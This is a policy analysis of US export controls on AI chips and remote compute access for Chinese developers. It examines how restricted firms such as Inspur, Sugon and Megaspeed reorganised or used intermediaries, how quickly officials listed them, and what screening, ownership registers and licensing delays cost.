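Identity checks at cloud providers don't cover chips that a developer already owns, but they do affect how it uses them. A developer that rents chips to serve its users can keep its own chips for training. If it loses the rented chips, it has to choose between serving users and training. DeepSeek has apparently been making this choice. Since mid-November it has restricted its chatbot to give training priority, for example by limiting the length of documents it accepts, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July, soon after releasing Kimi K3, and limited usage again in October. Part of the loss may therefore fall first on service quality and revenue, with training slowing later or by less.

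Smuggled chips are another source of compute. Industry insiders told the Journal that China has built several large clusters from them, including Blackwell chips, but that these clusters fall far short of what it needs for training. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers must have rented or smuggled the chips, but we can't tell which from the models. If the rule makes renting harder, smuggling becomes more profitable.

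The main legal substitute is Huawei. People familiar with the matter said that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If DeepSeek succeeds mainly with these chips, it will have shown that Chinese hardware can handle frontier training. Supply would still be a problem. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. Even if each one matched an H100, a full year's output would replace less than two thirds of the rented compute that ChinaTalk estimated, and other customers already want those chips. Huawei has filled one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with many of them, but the site has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American data centre.

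Developers can also make up for missing compute by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing. A cloud provider is unlikely to notice, because it can't see the training data. The company that owns the stronger model is better placed to catch it, by checking who sends unusually large numbers of questions. Distillation is one reason ChinaTalk expects the gap in model quality to be smaller than the gap in compute. But a distilled model still needs chips to serve its users, and BIS's threshold is low enough to cover large deployments.

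Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of a shortage of computing capacity. This suggests the substitutes were not making up the shortfall even before the rule. But people disagree about whether more pressure will help in the long run. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks tighter controls could push Chinese companies to work harder on their own chips, though she expects this to take a while.

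Restricting cloud access would also reduce what the US government can learn about Chinese companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, open access helps it see what they are doing. American officials can press a provider in Johor for its billing records because the provider wants more NVIDIA chips, but they have no such leverage over a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei chips.

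## What happens when a restricted developer reorganises into new companies?

A provider uses an identity check to learn which company it is dealing with. A restricted developer can respond by reorganising into a new company or by having another company deal on its behalf. Businesses also register subsidiaries, sell shares and move offices for ordinary reasons, and most of the legal tests ignore the motive. Each test depends on a particular fact, such as a name, a shareholding or the location of a head office, so the result depends on which facts the reorganisation changes.

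### Five changes and five tests

Suppose BIS has put Northlake, an invented AI developer in Beijing, on the Entity List. Some time later a company that nobody has heard of asks to rent a large cluster in Malaysia. It might be connected to Northlake in any of these ways:

- New subsidiary: Northlake has registered a company in Singapore under another name and owns all of it.
- Spin-off with the same staff: Northlake's managers and engineers have resigned and started a new company in Beijing. Northlake owns no part of it.
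- Stake sold below 50 percent: Northlake has sold 51 percent of the Singapore subsidiary to local investors. It keeps 49 percent and still appoints the board.
- Moved headquarters: Northlake's founders have put a Singapore holding company on top of Northlake and moved there with the people who train its models. The holding company signs the contract.
- Intermediary: an unrelated Singapore cloud company rents the cluster and passes the computing power on to Northlake.

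The table shows whether each test would identify the company that signs the contract. The 50 percent column assumes that BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule is back in force. The control column uses a test like Britain's, and the last column uses the customer checks in the remote access rule.

| Change | Name match | 50 percent rule | Control test | Headquarters test | Due diligence, with silence counted against the customer |
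|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subsidiary | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spin-off with the same staff | No | No | Only if Northlake still directs it | Yes | Yes |
| Stake sold below 50 percent | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Moved headquarters | No | No | No | No, if the move is genuine | Only if someone in China still owns or controls part of the group |
| Intermediary | No | No | No | Only if the seller learns who the real user is | Yes, unless the intermediary lies convincingly |

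Name matching misses every new company because officials have not yet heard of it. The 50 percent rule catches only the wholly owned subsidiary.

When a developer moves its headquarters by putting the listed company under a new holding company, the listing does not cover the holding company. A listing extends to the companies a listed party owns, but not to its owners. The control test does not cover the holding company either, because no listed party controls it. BIS could change both results by listing the founders or the holding company itself.

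How the headquarters test applies to the 49 percent stake depends on who counts as the "ultimate parent", which BIS has not settled. The spin-off stayed in Beijing, so it is as restricted as Northlake was.

Due diligence, in the last column, does best. The other tests give an answer once somebody has the facts, while due diligence is a way of getting the facts, with a default for when they are missing. A "yes" in that column means that honest answers, or a refusal to answer, would alert the seller to the Chinese connection, not that the sale always needs a licence. According to the National Law Review, the checks concern owners and controllers "located or headquartered" in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese founder who really has moved to Singapore may no longer count.

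### Sugon, Inspur and their successors

The best-documented reorganisations involve companies that make servers, and they cover several of these forms.

BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese server maker with military ties, in 2019. TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* summarises New York Times reporting that Sugon's leadership then formed Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and kept its business relationships with NVIDIA, Intel and Microsoft. BIS added Nettrix to the Entity List in March 2025. By then the headquarters test had restricted Nettrix's purchases of the most advanced chips for 17 months, without anyone having to prove who had founded the company.

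The same batch of listings included six subsidiaries of Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers. BIS had listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023 for trying to get American technology for military supercomputers. Intel and other American suppliers kept selling to an Inspur subsidiary that the listing did not cover. That subsidiary had shared its parent's address, but within days of the listing it registered a new one about two kilometres away. When a reporter visited the new address, a security guard said that few people worked there and that Inspur was really based at the industrial park down the street, according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*.

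The 2025 listings did not include Inspur's American arm, although Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* presents them as closing the gap for subsidiaries. The American arm had changed the sign outside its Silicon Valley office from Inspur to Aivres. Court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group, according to International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*.

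From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia. More than $3 billion of this was computers containing NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and related equipment. The Times and the data firm ImportGenius calculated these figures from trade records, which show the goods went to data centres and technology firms serving companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. International Business Times UK cautions that the records do not establish that anyone illegally moved restricted chips to China. Aivres did not respond to the Times, and NVIDIA said it sold to well-known partners who work with it to follow the export rules.

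Almost none of the tests in the table clearly covers Aivres. Its name no longer matches Inspur's. As an American company, it is outside the Affiliates Rule. The headquarters test governs exports, and a sale from NVIDIA to a company in California is not an export. American law forbids anyone to buy restricted goods on behalf of a listed company, but investigators have to show whom Aivres was buying for. Jordan Nanos, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, asked of the officials, "Are they trying to ban them, or are they not?" He told the Times that Aivres worked with the same servers, employees and offices as its parent.

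The remote access rule has narrowed the gap. Aivres now needs a licence to send these servers to Malaysia, whoever owns the company, because the destination alone requires one.

The Times also describes Maginfra, a company that appeared in China in 2025. In six months it imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia, including over 1,500 priced like high-end AI machines. The records don't list the chips inside. Maginfra has no direct formal link to Inspur, but it is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and many of its patents came from inventors who had worked for Inspur, according to the data company WireScreen. The legal representative of Maginfra's parent company has also held posts at firms tied to Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners.

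This is good evidence that the companies are connected, but it does not prove that Inspur controls Maginfra. Neither company answered the Times's questions. US officials still approved a licence for Maginfra to buy NVIDIA's H200 chips in 2026. Either they missed the connection or they did not think it mattered. Reviewing individual licence applications may therefore be no better at identifying a restricted company's successor than checking names against a list.

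### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore rather than an AI developer, shows how much money can pass through an intermediary. It bought chips and placed them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China.

The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International. It was renamed Megaspeed in March 2023, and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, a company named after Megaspeed's managing director at the time, who is better known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 the shares passed to Swiftdata, a company about a month old. Megaspeed's assets then grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3 billion a year later, according to the filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

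News organisations give different totals for its purchases of NVIDIA hardware:

- at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg, as reported in The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*;
- $4.8 billion between June 2024 and February 2026, according to the New York Times, as reported in The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026);
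- at least $7.5 billion, the figure ChinaTalk uses.

The periods differ, and the counts may include different subsidiaries. Adding these sums to the Aivres total could result in double counting, because Megaspeed was one of Aivres's customers.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list that June. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. These dates come from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that prosecutors had brought no charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA by November 11, 2026.

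NVIDIA's no-sell list seems to have failed in the same way as an official list of names. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly kept receiving large shipments of NVIDIA chips for eight months after NVIDIA listed the parent. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* adds that the chips may have come from NVIDIA or through third parties, and that NVIDIA says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. If NVIDIA is right, the shipments resulted more from a decision by officials than from a gap in the list.

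One of two separate suspicions about Megaspeed is that it smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Singapore is investigating whether somebody made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and Malaysia is looking into re-exports too, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

The other suspicion is that Megaspeed bought chips on behalf of Alibaba, which used them remotely. The US government tolerated such rentals for years, so the legal question is how closely the purchases were tied to one Chinese customer. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity and took some of their assets as security. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*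 reports that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business to Apex. A person familiar with the deal told reporters that such prepayments are common between data centre firms and their customers.

A customer that pays billions in advance and can seize the business if the deal goes wrong may have more say over it than many shareholders. But under a 50 percent rule, its stake counts as zero. A control test might cover this arrangement, depending on the contract. The headquarters test might too, because its wording includes chips supplied "for" a Chinese company.

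On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List. They include Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, which BIS had to name separately because Megaspeed's listing would not have covered it. Alibaba itself is not on the list. It called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS had alleged only a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved, and according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*, it was unclear what evidence the agency had.

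Another of the seven, MSFusion of Malaysia, denies any shareholding link with Megaspeed. But a Malaysian developer that sold land to MSFusion called it a Megaspeed subsidiary in stock exchange filings, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. A chip seller applying a 50 percent rule would have had to decide which account to believe.

The listing did have one effect that American law alone would not have produced. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise the country's data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies.

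### Can officials list a new company in time?

Suppose officials need a year to discover a new company, assemble the evidence and list it. The company registers on January 1, spends a month arranging a cluster and trains a model from February to the end of April. The listing arrives the following January, eight months after the run ended. In the 11 months between getting the cluster and being listed, the company has time for more than three such runs:

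11 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7

Officials would have to act by mid-March, ten or eleven weeks after the company formed, to interrupt the first run halfway through.

Actual listings have often taken longer than a year. One example is Corad Technology, a Hong Kong company that BIS listed in August 2019. More than two years later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added three affiliates in Shenzhen, Singapore and Japan, which it said had been involved in selling Western technology to Iran's military and to North Korean front companies. Four such delays look like this:

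| Company listed | Earlier warning | Date of listing | Delay | Three-month training runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corad's three affiliates | BIS lists Corad, August 2019 | November 2021 | 27 months | 9 |
| Inspur's six subsidiaries | BIS lists Inspur Group, March 2023 | March 2025 | 24 months | 8 |
| Nettrix | BIS lists Sugon, June 2019 | March 2025 | 69 months | 23 |
| Megaspeed | NVIDIA stops sales to it, June 2025 | November 2026 | 17 months | 5 |

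Slow listings attract more attention than quick ones, so these cases are not a fair sample. None of the companies was training a frontier model, and BIS may not have known about some of them at the start of the period. The delays had different causes. In Megaspeed's case, Commerce reportedly paused its inquiry at prosecutors' request. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might also have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listings.

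Good statistics on how quickly sanctioned networks replace lost companies are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. One of the clearest is the case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman whom American officials accuse of supplying Iran's missile programme. The Treasury blocked his company, LIMMT, in June 2006 under Executive Order 13382. In 2014 federal prosecutors alleged that he had since used front companies to make more than 165 dollar transactions worth about $8.5 million. The Treasury blocked eight of those companies the same day, almost eight years after it blocked LIMMT.

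A new company can gain a supplier's trust fairly quickly. RiCloud AI, a California company with links to a parent in Shenzhen, became an NVIDIA partner about ten weeks after incorporating, according to International Business Times UK. Nobody has shown that RiCloud did anything wrong or that it replaced a listed company. But ten weeks is shorter than the training run in the example, and a small fraction of the time BIS took in any of the four cases.

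The headquarters test avoids the delay because it applies to a new company from its first day. BIS's private letters to individual sellers are also much quicker than a listing, but they don't inform other sellers.

### Are frontier developers too big to hide?

A reorganised frontier developer may be easier for regulators to detect than Li Fangwei's front companies were. His 165 transactions averaged about $52,000 each, while Heim and Egan estimated that renting enough compute for a frontier training run would cost at least $350 million, nearly 7,000 times as much. A payment front needs only a bank account and a registered address, but a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of linked chips, a team of researchers who are often well known in their field, and investors or a wealthy parent company. It also usually wants people to use its model, so it has to make the model's existence public.

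Developers themselves seem to feel these limits. In November 2026, insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were seeking access through local companies in the United States and Europe, and that such arrangements would be risky. They also expected clusters large enough to train new models to be hard to find, according to the Hindustan Times.

The cases above left financial traces. Megaspeed's assets grew ninetyfold in a year, which made it conspicuous, and American investigators had noticed it by 2024. In November 2026, Bloomberg used loan documents to find Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. A Chinese firm had offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the documents gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and identified the Taiwanese manufacturer, according to The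 Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

Somebody got at least one GB300 rack into Shanghai, although NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said that such systems were too big to smuggle. A rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and is about the size of a very large refrigerator. Another firm at the site had described a Blackwell server in loan papers from late 2025, about a year before the public heard of it. A single rack holds only 72 chips, so this find doesn't show that anyone could hide a frontier cluster.

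Megaspeed did operate on that scale. At one point it was due to rent 68.4 megawatts in a single Malaysian facility. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so if all the power went to such servers, the site could run:

68,400 ÷ 10.2 × 8 ≈ 53,600 chips

Cooling would take some of the power, but this is still well above the roughly 29,000 that a frontier run needs at realistic speeds. The data centre's owner, Bridge, told its lenders in February 2026 that it had given the capacity to another cloud provider.

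A new company's staff can also reveal its ties to a restricted one. WireScreen connected Maginfra to Inspur through the names on patents, and Nettrix's founders were former Sugon executives. A developer that rebuilt itself under another name would probably be easier to recognise than Maginfra or Nettrix, because AI researchers publish papers and their employers like to advertise them.

The size argument holds up reasonably well as a claim about detection, but much less well as a claim about control. Aivres sponsored NVIDIA's annual conference while it was exporting billions of dollars of servers. It hardly needed to hide, since it was not on a list and no rule clearly covered it. Megaspeed continued to receive chips through a subsidiary after both its main supplier and the US government suspected it.

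The evidence is also biased, because it includes only networks that were discovered. A more careful developer might spread its purchases among smaller companies, which would be slower and more expensive but would attract less attention. The cases also concern companies that supply hardware or rent it out, and no published case so far shows a listed frontier developer closing down and training its next model under a new identity. Chinese developers had little reason to try this while they could rent chips under their own names, so the lack of such cases before November 2026 is weak evidence of what they will do now.

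### Asking who is behind the customer

BIS designed the customer checks in the remote access rule partly with restructurings and spin-offs in mind. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the checks cover ownership, control or "other involvement" by people and companies in the embargoed countries. Apex held no reported shares in Speedmatrix, but its prepayment and its claim on the business would surely count as "other involvement".

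The intermediary in the Northlake example can no longer simply keep its customer secret, but it could invent a customer, which the presumption against silence would not prevent. The seller needs an independent way to test the answer, and even an inspection may not provide it. In its defence, Megaspeed says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA all carried out on-site checks or reviews in 2025, but the ministry later said that it had never cleared the company. An inspector who finds chips in their racks learns where they are that day, but not who logs in to use them or where they will be in a month.

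BIS is also trying to make foreign governments do some of the checking. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export control status for the country. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it acts against fraud and false declarations. The threat of these penalties could push such a government to investigate more, but the penalties would also affect every compliant data centre in the country.

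### Listing addresses

In June 2024 BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because shell companies supplying Russia had made heavy use of them. A seller needs a licence to supply anyone at a listed address, including a newly registered company. Officials therefore don't have to learn each new company's name, which makes this one of the few quick ways to deal with shell companies that are set up in large numbers.

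Listing addresses works less well for frontier developers. Inspur's subsidiary changed its registered address within days, with only some paperwork. Listing Swiftdata's address would have restricted the wrong company. When The Straits Times visited in November 2026, it found an interior design firm that said it had been the sole occupier for more than four years and had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The address of a data centre would be a better target, because a company can't move 50,000 chips to a new site in a week.

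### Treating a new company as the old one

None of the American tests directly covers a spin-off that has the listed company's staff but not its shareholders. A successor rule would cover it by treating the new company as the listed one if enough of the business carried over, based on factors such as people, technology, customers and premises.

American export law already contains pieces of such a rule. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a party from taking part in any exports, usually as punishment for a violation. To prevent evasion, it can extend some of these orders to people and companies related to that party by ownership, control, position, affiliation or business connection, including those who become related later. The related party normally gets notice and a chance to object. In a 2002 case against the chemical company Sigma-Aldrich, an administrative law judge held that a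 company that buys a business can be liable for that business's earlier export violations if there is enough continuity between the two.

BIS could adapt the idea to the Entity List, and Nettrix would have been a strong candidate. But it would be hard to decide how much continuity is enough. SkyVault AI, a young data centre company whose American entity SoftBank bought in 2026, had a former Megaspeed executive among its leaders, according to The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm*. One shared executive is weak evidence that one company continues another, and engineers often leave restricted companies for better jobs. If sellers had to make this judgment themselves, many would probably refuse anyone who had worked for a restricted company.

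Officials are better placed to judge whether a new company is a continuation of the restricted developer, because they can gather evidence and give the company a right of reply. But this process takes time, and the new company can train models while it waits. BIS might prevent this by restricting the company provisionally and hearing its objections within a few weeks. If the restriction were a mistake, an innocent start-up would lose access to compute for a month or two, which could put some start-ups out of business.

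### Registers of beneficial owners

Several of these tests would be easier to apply if sellers could look up who owns a company. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, ordered a federal register of company ownership and required most small companies to give FinCEN the names of their beneficial owners. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in an American state still have to report, and they can leave out owners who are American.

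The retreat removed from the register the companies that a Chinese developer would need in order to rent chips in Virginia without attracting notice. But the original register would also have had large gaps. It exempted companies with an office, more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in revenue in the United States, so it would probably have missed Aivres. It collected the names of individual owners, but Inspur's majority owner is the province of Shandong. FinCEN could share the information with government agencies and, if the customer agreed, with banks, but chip sellers and cloud providers had no right to see it.

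It would have worked best on small, recently formed companies, as most shells are. A federal investigator could at least have asked who had signed for a new company that wanted 10,000 chips.

Anyone could find out from Singapore's public company records that Swiftdata owned all of Megaspeed and that the same man was the sole director of both. But Singapore lets only officials see the names of the people who ultimately control a company. CNA calls Alice Huang the controlling shareholder of Megaspeed, but the filings that reporters describe name only Swiftdata, and the company says she left in August 2025. European registers have also become harder to search since the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access on privacy grounds in November 2022.

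### Counting affiliates together

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, treats corporate groups differently, by counting their revenue together. Its strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A company therefore can't avoid these duties by putting its training team in a subsidiary with no income.

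Unlike a listing, this definition covers the parent and sister companies. In Northlake's case, it would cover the new subsidiary, the 49 percent stake (if appointing the board amounts to control) and the Singapore holding company. It would not cover the spin-off or the intermediary unless Northlake or its founders secretly controlled them.

SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. A regulator trying to limit training would want to combine both, so that five sister companies each renting 700 H100s would count as one customer renting 3,500. BIS's threshold could work this way if the agency counted compute across each corporate group, including in unconnected data centres.

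The definition is also easier to apply in California than it would be in Johor. SB 53 covers companies that mostly operate openly, publish accounts or answer to investors, and can expect the state's attorney general to sue them if they misreport. A cloud provider faced with five unfamiliar companies from Singapore has only their word that they are unrelated, unless it can compare their directors, bank accounts, engineers and login addresses.

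## What do the two approaches cost, and are they enforced?

Transaction screening requires the cloud provider or chip seller to pay skilled staff for work such as comparing the directors, bank accounts and login addresses of five unfamiliar companies. Lists leave more of the work to the government, but they can badly hurt a company that officials name by mistake. Both approaches depend on officials who have the time and will to enforce them.

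### What do banks spend on checks?

Banks' compliance spending gives a rough idea of how expensive checking can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. It estimated that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on financial crime compliance in 2022. In its 2023 survey, the company put the worldwide total at $206.1 billion. Banks probably didn't cut their spending by a quarter in a year, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

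American institutions spent nearly 180 times as much on compliance in 2022 as the $229 million FinCEN received in the 2024 federal budget. Their spending includes the cost of checking names against sanctions lists, so it isn't the price of transaction screening alone, but it does show how much of the burden falls on private companies.

A scheme for compute should cost far less because it would cover far fewer customers. Egan and Heim's first suggested threshold, the compute used to train GPT-4 (roughly $50 million worth), would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The providers that can serve such customers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, could also afford the staff to run it.

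Suppose a thorough investigation of a customer's ownership costs $100,000 (an invented figure). That is about 0.03 percent of a $350 million contract for a frontier training run, and 1.25 percent of the about $8 million a customer pays to rent 758 H100s for 90 days. For someone who rents a small server for $1,000 a month, it is more than eight years' rent.

BIS expects the remote access rule to bring in about a hundred extra licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. That number understates the work, since a seller has to ask about a data centre's customers even for sales that turn out to need no licence.

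### Refusing more business than the rules require

The larger cost may be lawful business that never takes place. In 2010 the FATF project team warned that if governments asked banks for more vigilance than their abilities or information allowed, banks might turn away high-risk customers or stop serving a whole manufacturing sector or country. The team called this possible result an "undesired de facto embargo".

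Chip sellers have similarly gone further than the remote access rule requires. NVIDIA halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and other sellers refused to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers.

Chip manufacturers have become cautious too. The rule ended an option that let them clear advanced chips for Chinese designers on their own certification. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most of the phone chips eventually. Until then, it is riskier for a manufacturer to ship chips that might need a licence than to wait.

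In early November, before BIS had issued the rule, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

Officials who want Chinese developers to have less compute may welcome some of this caution. But it also affects Malaysian and Indonesian companies with no connection to China, which may have to wait for servers they are entitled to buy. Some sellers will presumably become less cautious once they see how BIS applies the rule. A list causes less of this problem because a seller that finds no match has some reason to go ahead with the sale.

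### How Xiaomi got off a Pentagon list

A mistaken listing mainly harms the company that officials have named. In January 2021 the US Defense Department added Xiaomi to a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The listing didn't stop Xiaomi from buying chips, but an executive order barred Americans from investing in companies on the list. Xiaomi sued within weeks.

The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence, and on an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received from a Chinese ministry for his contribution to the country's economy. In March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence too weak to show that the Chinese military controlled Xiaomi or was affiliated with it. He suspended the listing, and in May the department agreed to drop it.

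Xiaomi won because a court could examine the department's reasons, which were poor. A company on the Entity List would find this much harder, because the 2018 law exempts BIS's decisions from the kind of review that Xiaomi obtained. Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, sued, but in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend its listing, holding that Esquel was unlikely to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its legal powers. Most companies can only ask the interagency committee to remove them, which requires a unanimous vote.

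A company that OFAC has blocked can get a court to review the decision, but the government may show the judge classified evidence that the company never sees, so the company has to guess what it is accused of. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled an asset freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because officials had never told him the evidence against him. The following year, the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaeda list.

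Xiaomi's victory doesn't mean that most listings would fail in court. The Pentagon now lists companies under a different and broader law, section 1260H. In 2025 a federal judge upheld the section 1260H listings of DJI, a drone maker, and Hesai, which makes sensors for cars.

The Pentagon has also been inconsistent about whom it lists. In February 2026 it added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, then withdrew the list, and in June it named all three again. The Commerce Department approved chip sales to all three while they were off the list, Bloomberg reported (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). Commerce also approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025. It could approve these sales because the Pentagon's list doesn't restrict chip exports.

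Transaction screening spares a company the public accusation, but it can leave the company with nobody to sue. Xiaomi could challenge the Pentagon's decision to list it in 2021, but if a chip factory now holds back Xiaomi's order out of caution, a court has no official decision to review. A small start-up that several cloud providers turn away may never learn why.

### Will customers buy from someone else?

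Critics of the controls, including NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that China should stay dependent on American technology. On this view, a customer that can't get American chips or cloud services will pay a foreign competitor, which can use the money to improve its products. The argument applies to both approaches, but most strongly to rules that affect many customers.

Some exporters report losing sales like this. In August 2026, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, surveyed its members about export licensing delays. According to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, 82 percent of the firms facing delays said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. Only 31 firms took part, all with an interest in faster licences, and most of the delayed products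 were already available in China.

A Chinese developer that loses its Blackwell chips can't easily buy an equal number of equivalents from Huawei. China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the most advanced chips, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to have come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

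Supporters of the controls add that China would try to replace American chips anyway. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Journal that Chinese leaders have decided they can't depend on democratic countries' technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China already pursues self-reliance and limits foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese companies catch up.

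China's handling of the H200 supports this reply. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Beijing had let each company import 10,000 chips. Washington had approved 15 times as many for Tencent alone. Even after China allowed sales, the H200 brought in only about 2.2 percent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. NVIDIA has since stopped H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

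So the objection looks weak for the best chips over the next few years. It is stronger for older chips, where Huawei can compete, and in the long run, because developers who get used to writing software for Huawei's chips may not switch back.

### China's threat of countermeasures

China condemned the remote access rule the day after BIS announced it. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

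Neither statement named a countermeasure. Later that month China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States, which suggests that it wasn't ready to carry out one of its strongest threats. But China could still reinstate the ban, and Washington has already shown with the Affiliates Rule that it will suspend an export control as part of a trade deal.

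### BIS's licensing backlog

The average time BIS took to process a licence application rose from 38 days in fiscal year 2023 to 62 days in 2025. A letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributes this partly to the Commerce Department's loss of about a fifth of its employees. Over the same period, the number of applications BIS processed fell almost 20 percent, from 37,943 to about 30,500 (BIS's own figure). BIS nevertheless told Congress that it had processed licences "expeditiously".

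The average also covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so it leaves out the worst cases. Some companies had been waiting one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). The law requires officials to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

Several problems seem to have disrupted licensing at once. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that soon after President Trump took office in 2025, managers told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and that the pause lasted for months. Current and former employees told NPR that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler personally screens every application because he fears a wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting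 snags* (2026). In the same article, Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026, blamed high turnover and uncertainty about whether the administration wanted to restrict trade with China or promote it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS hadn't drawn up a long-term staffing plan since 2016, although its workload had grown a great deal. BIS officials said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning further ahead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

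The Commerce Department defends the slower pace as stricter review. A spokesperson said BIS would "no longer rubber-stamp license applications" that raise serious security questions, according to *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (Malay Mail, 2025). Stricter review would be a good reason for delay if BIS were catching more suspicious buyers, but its record on AI chips gives reason to doubt that.

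### What happened to the H200 applications?

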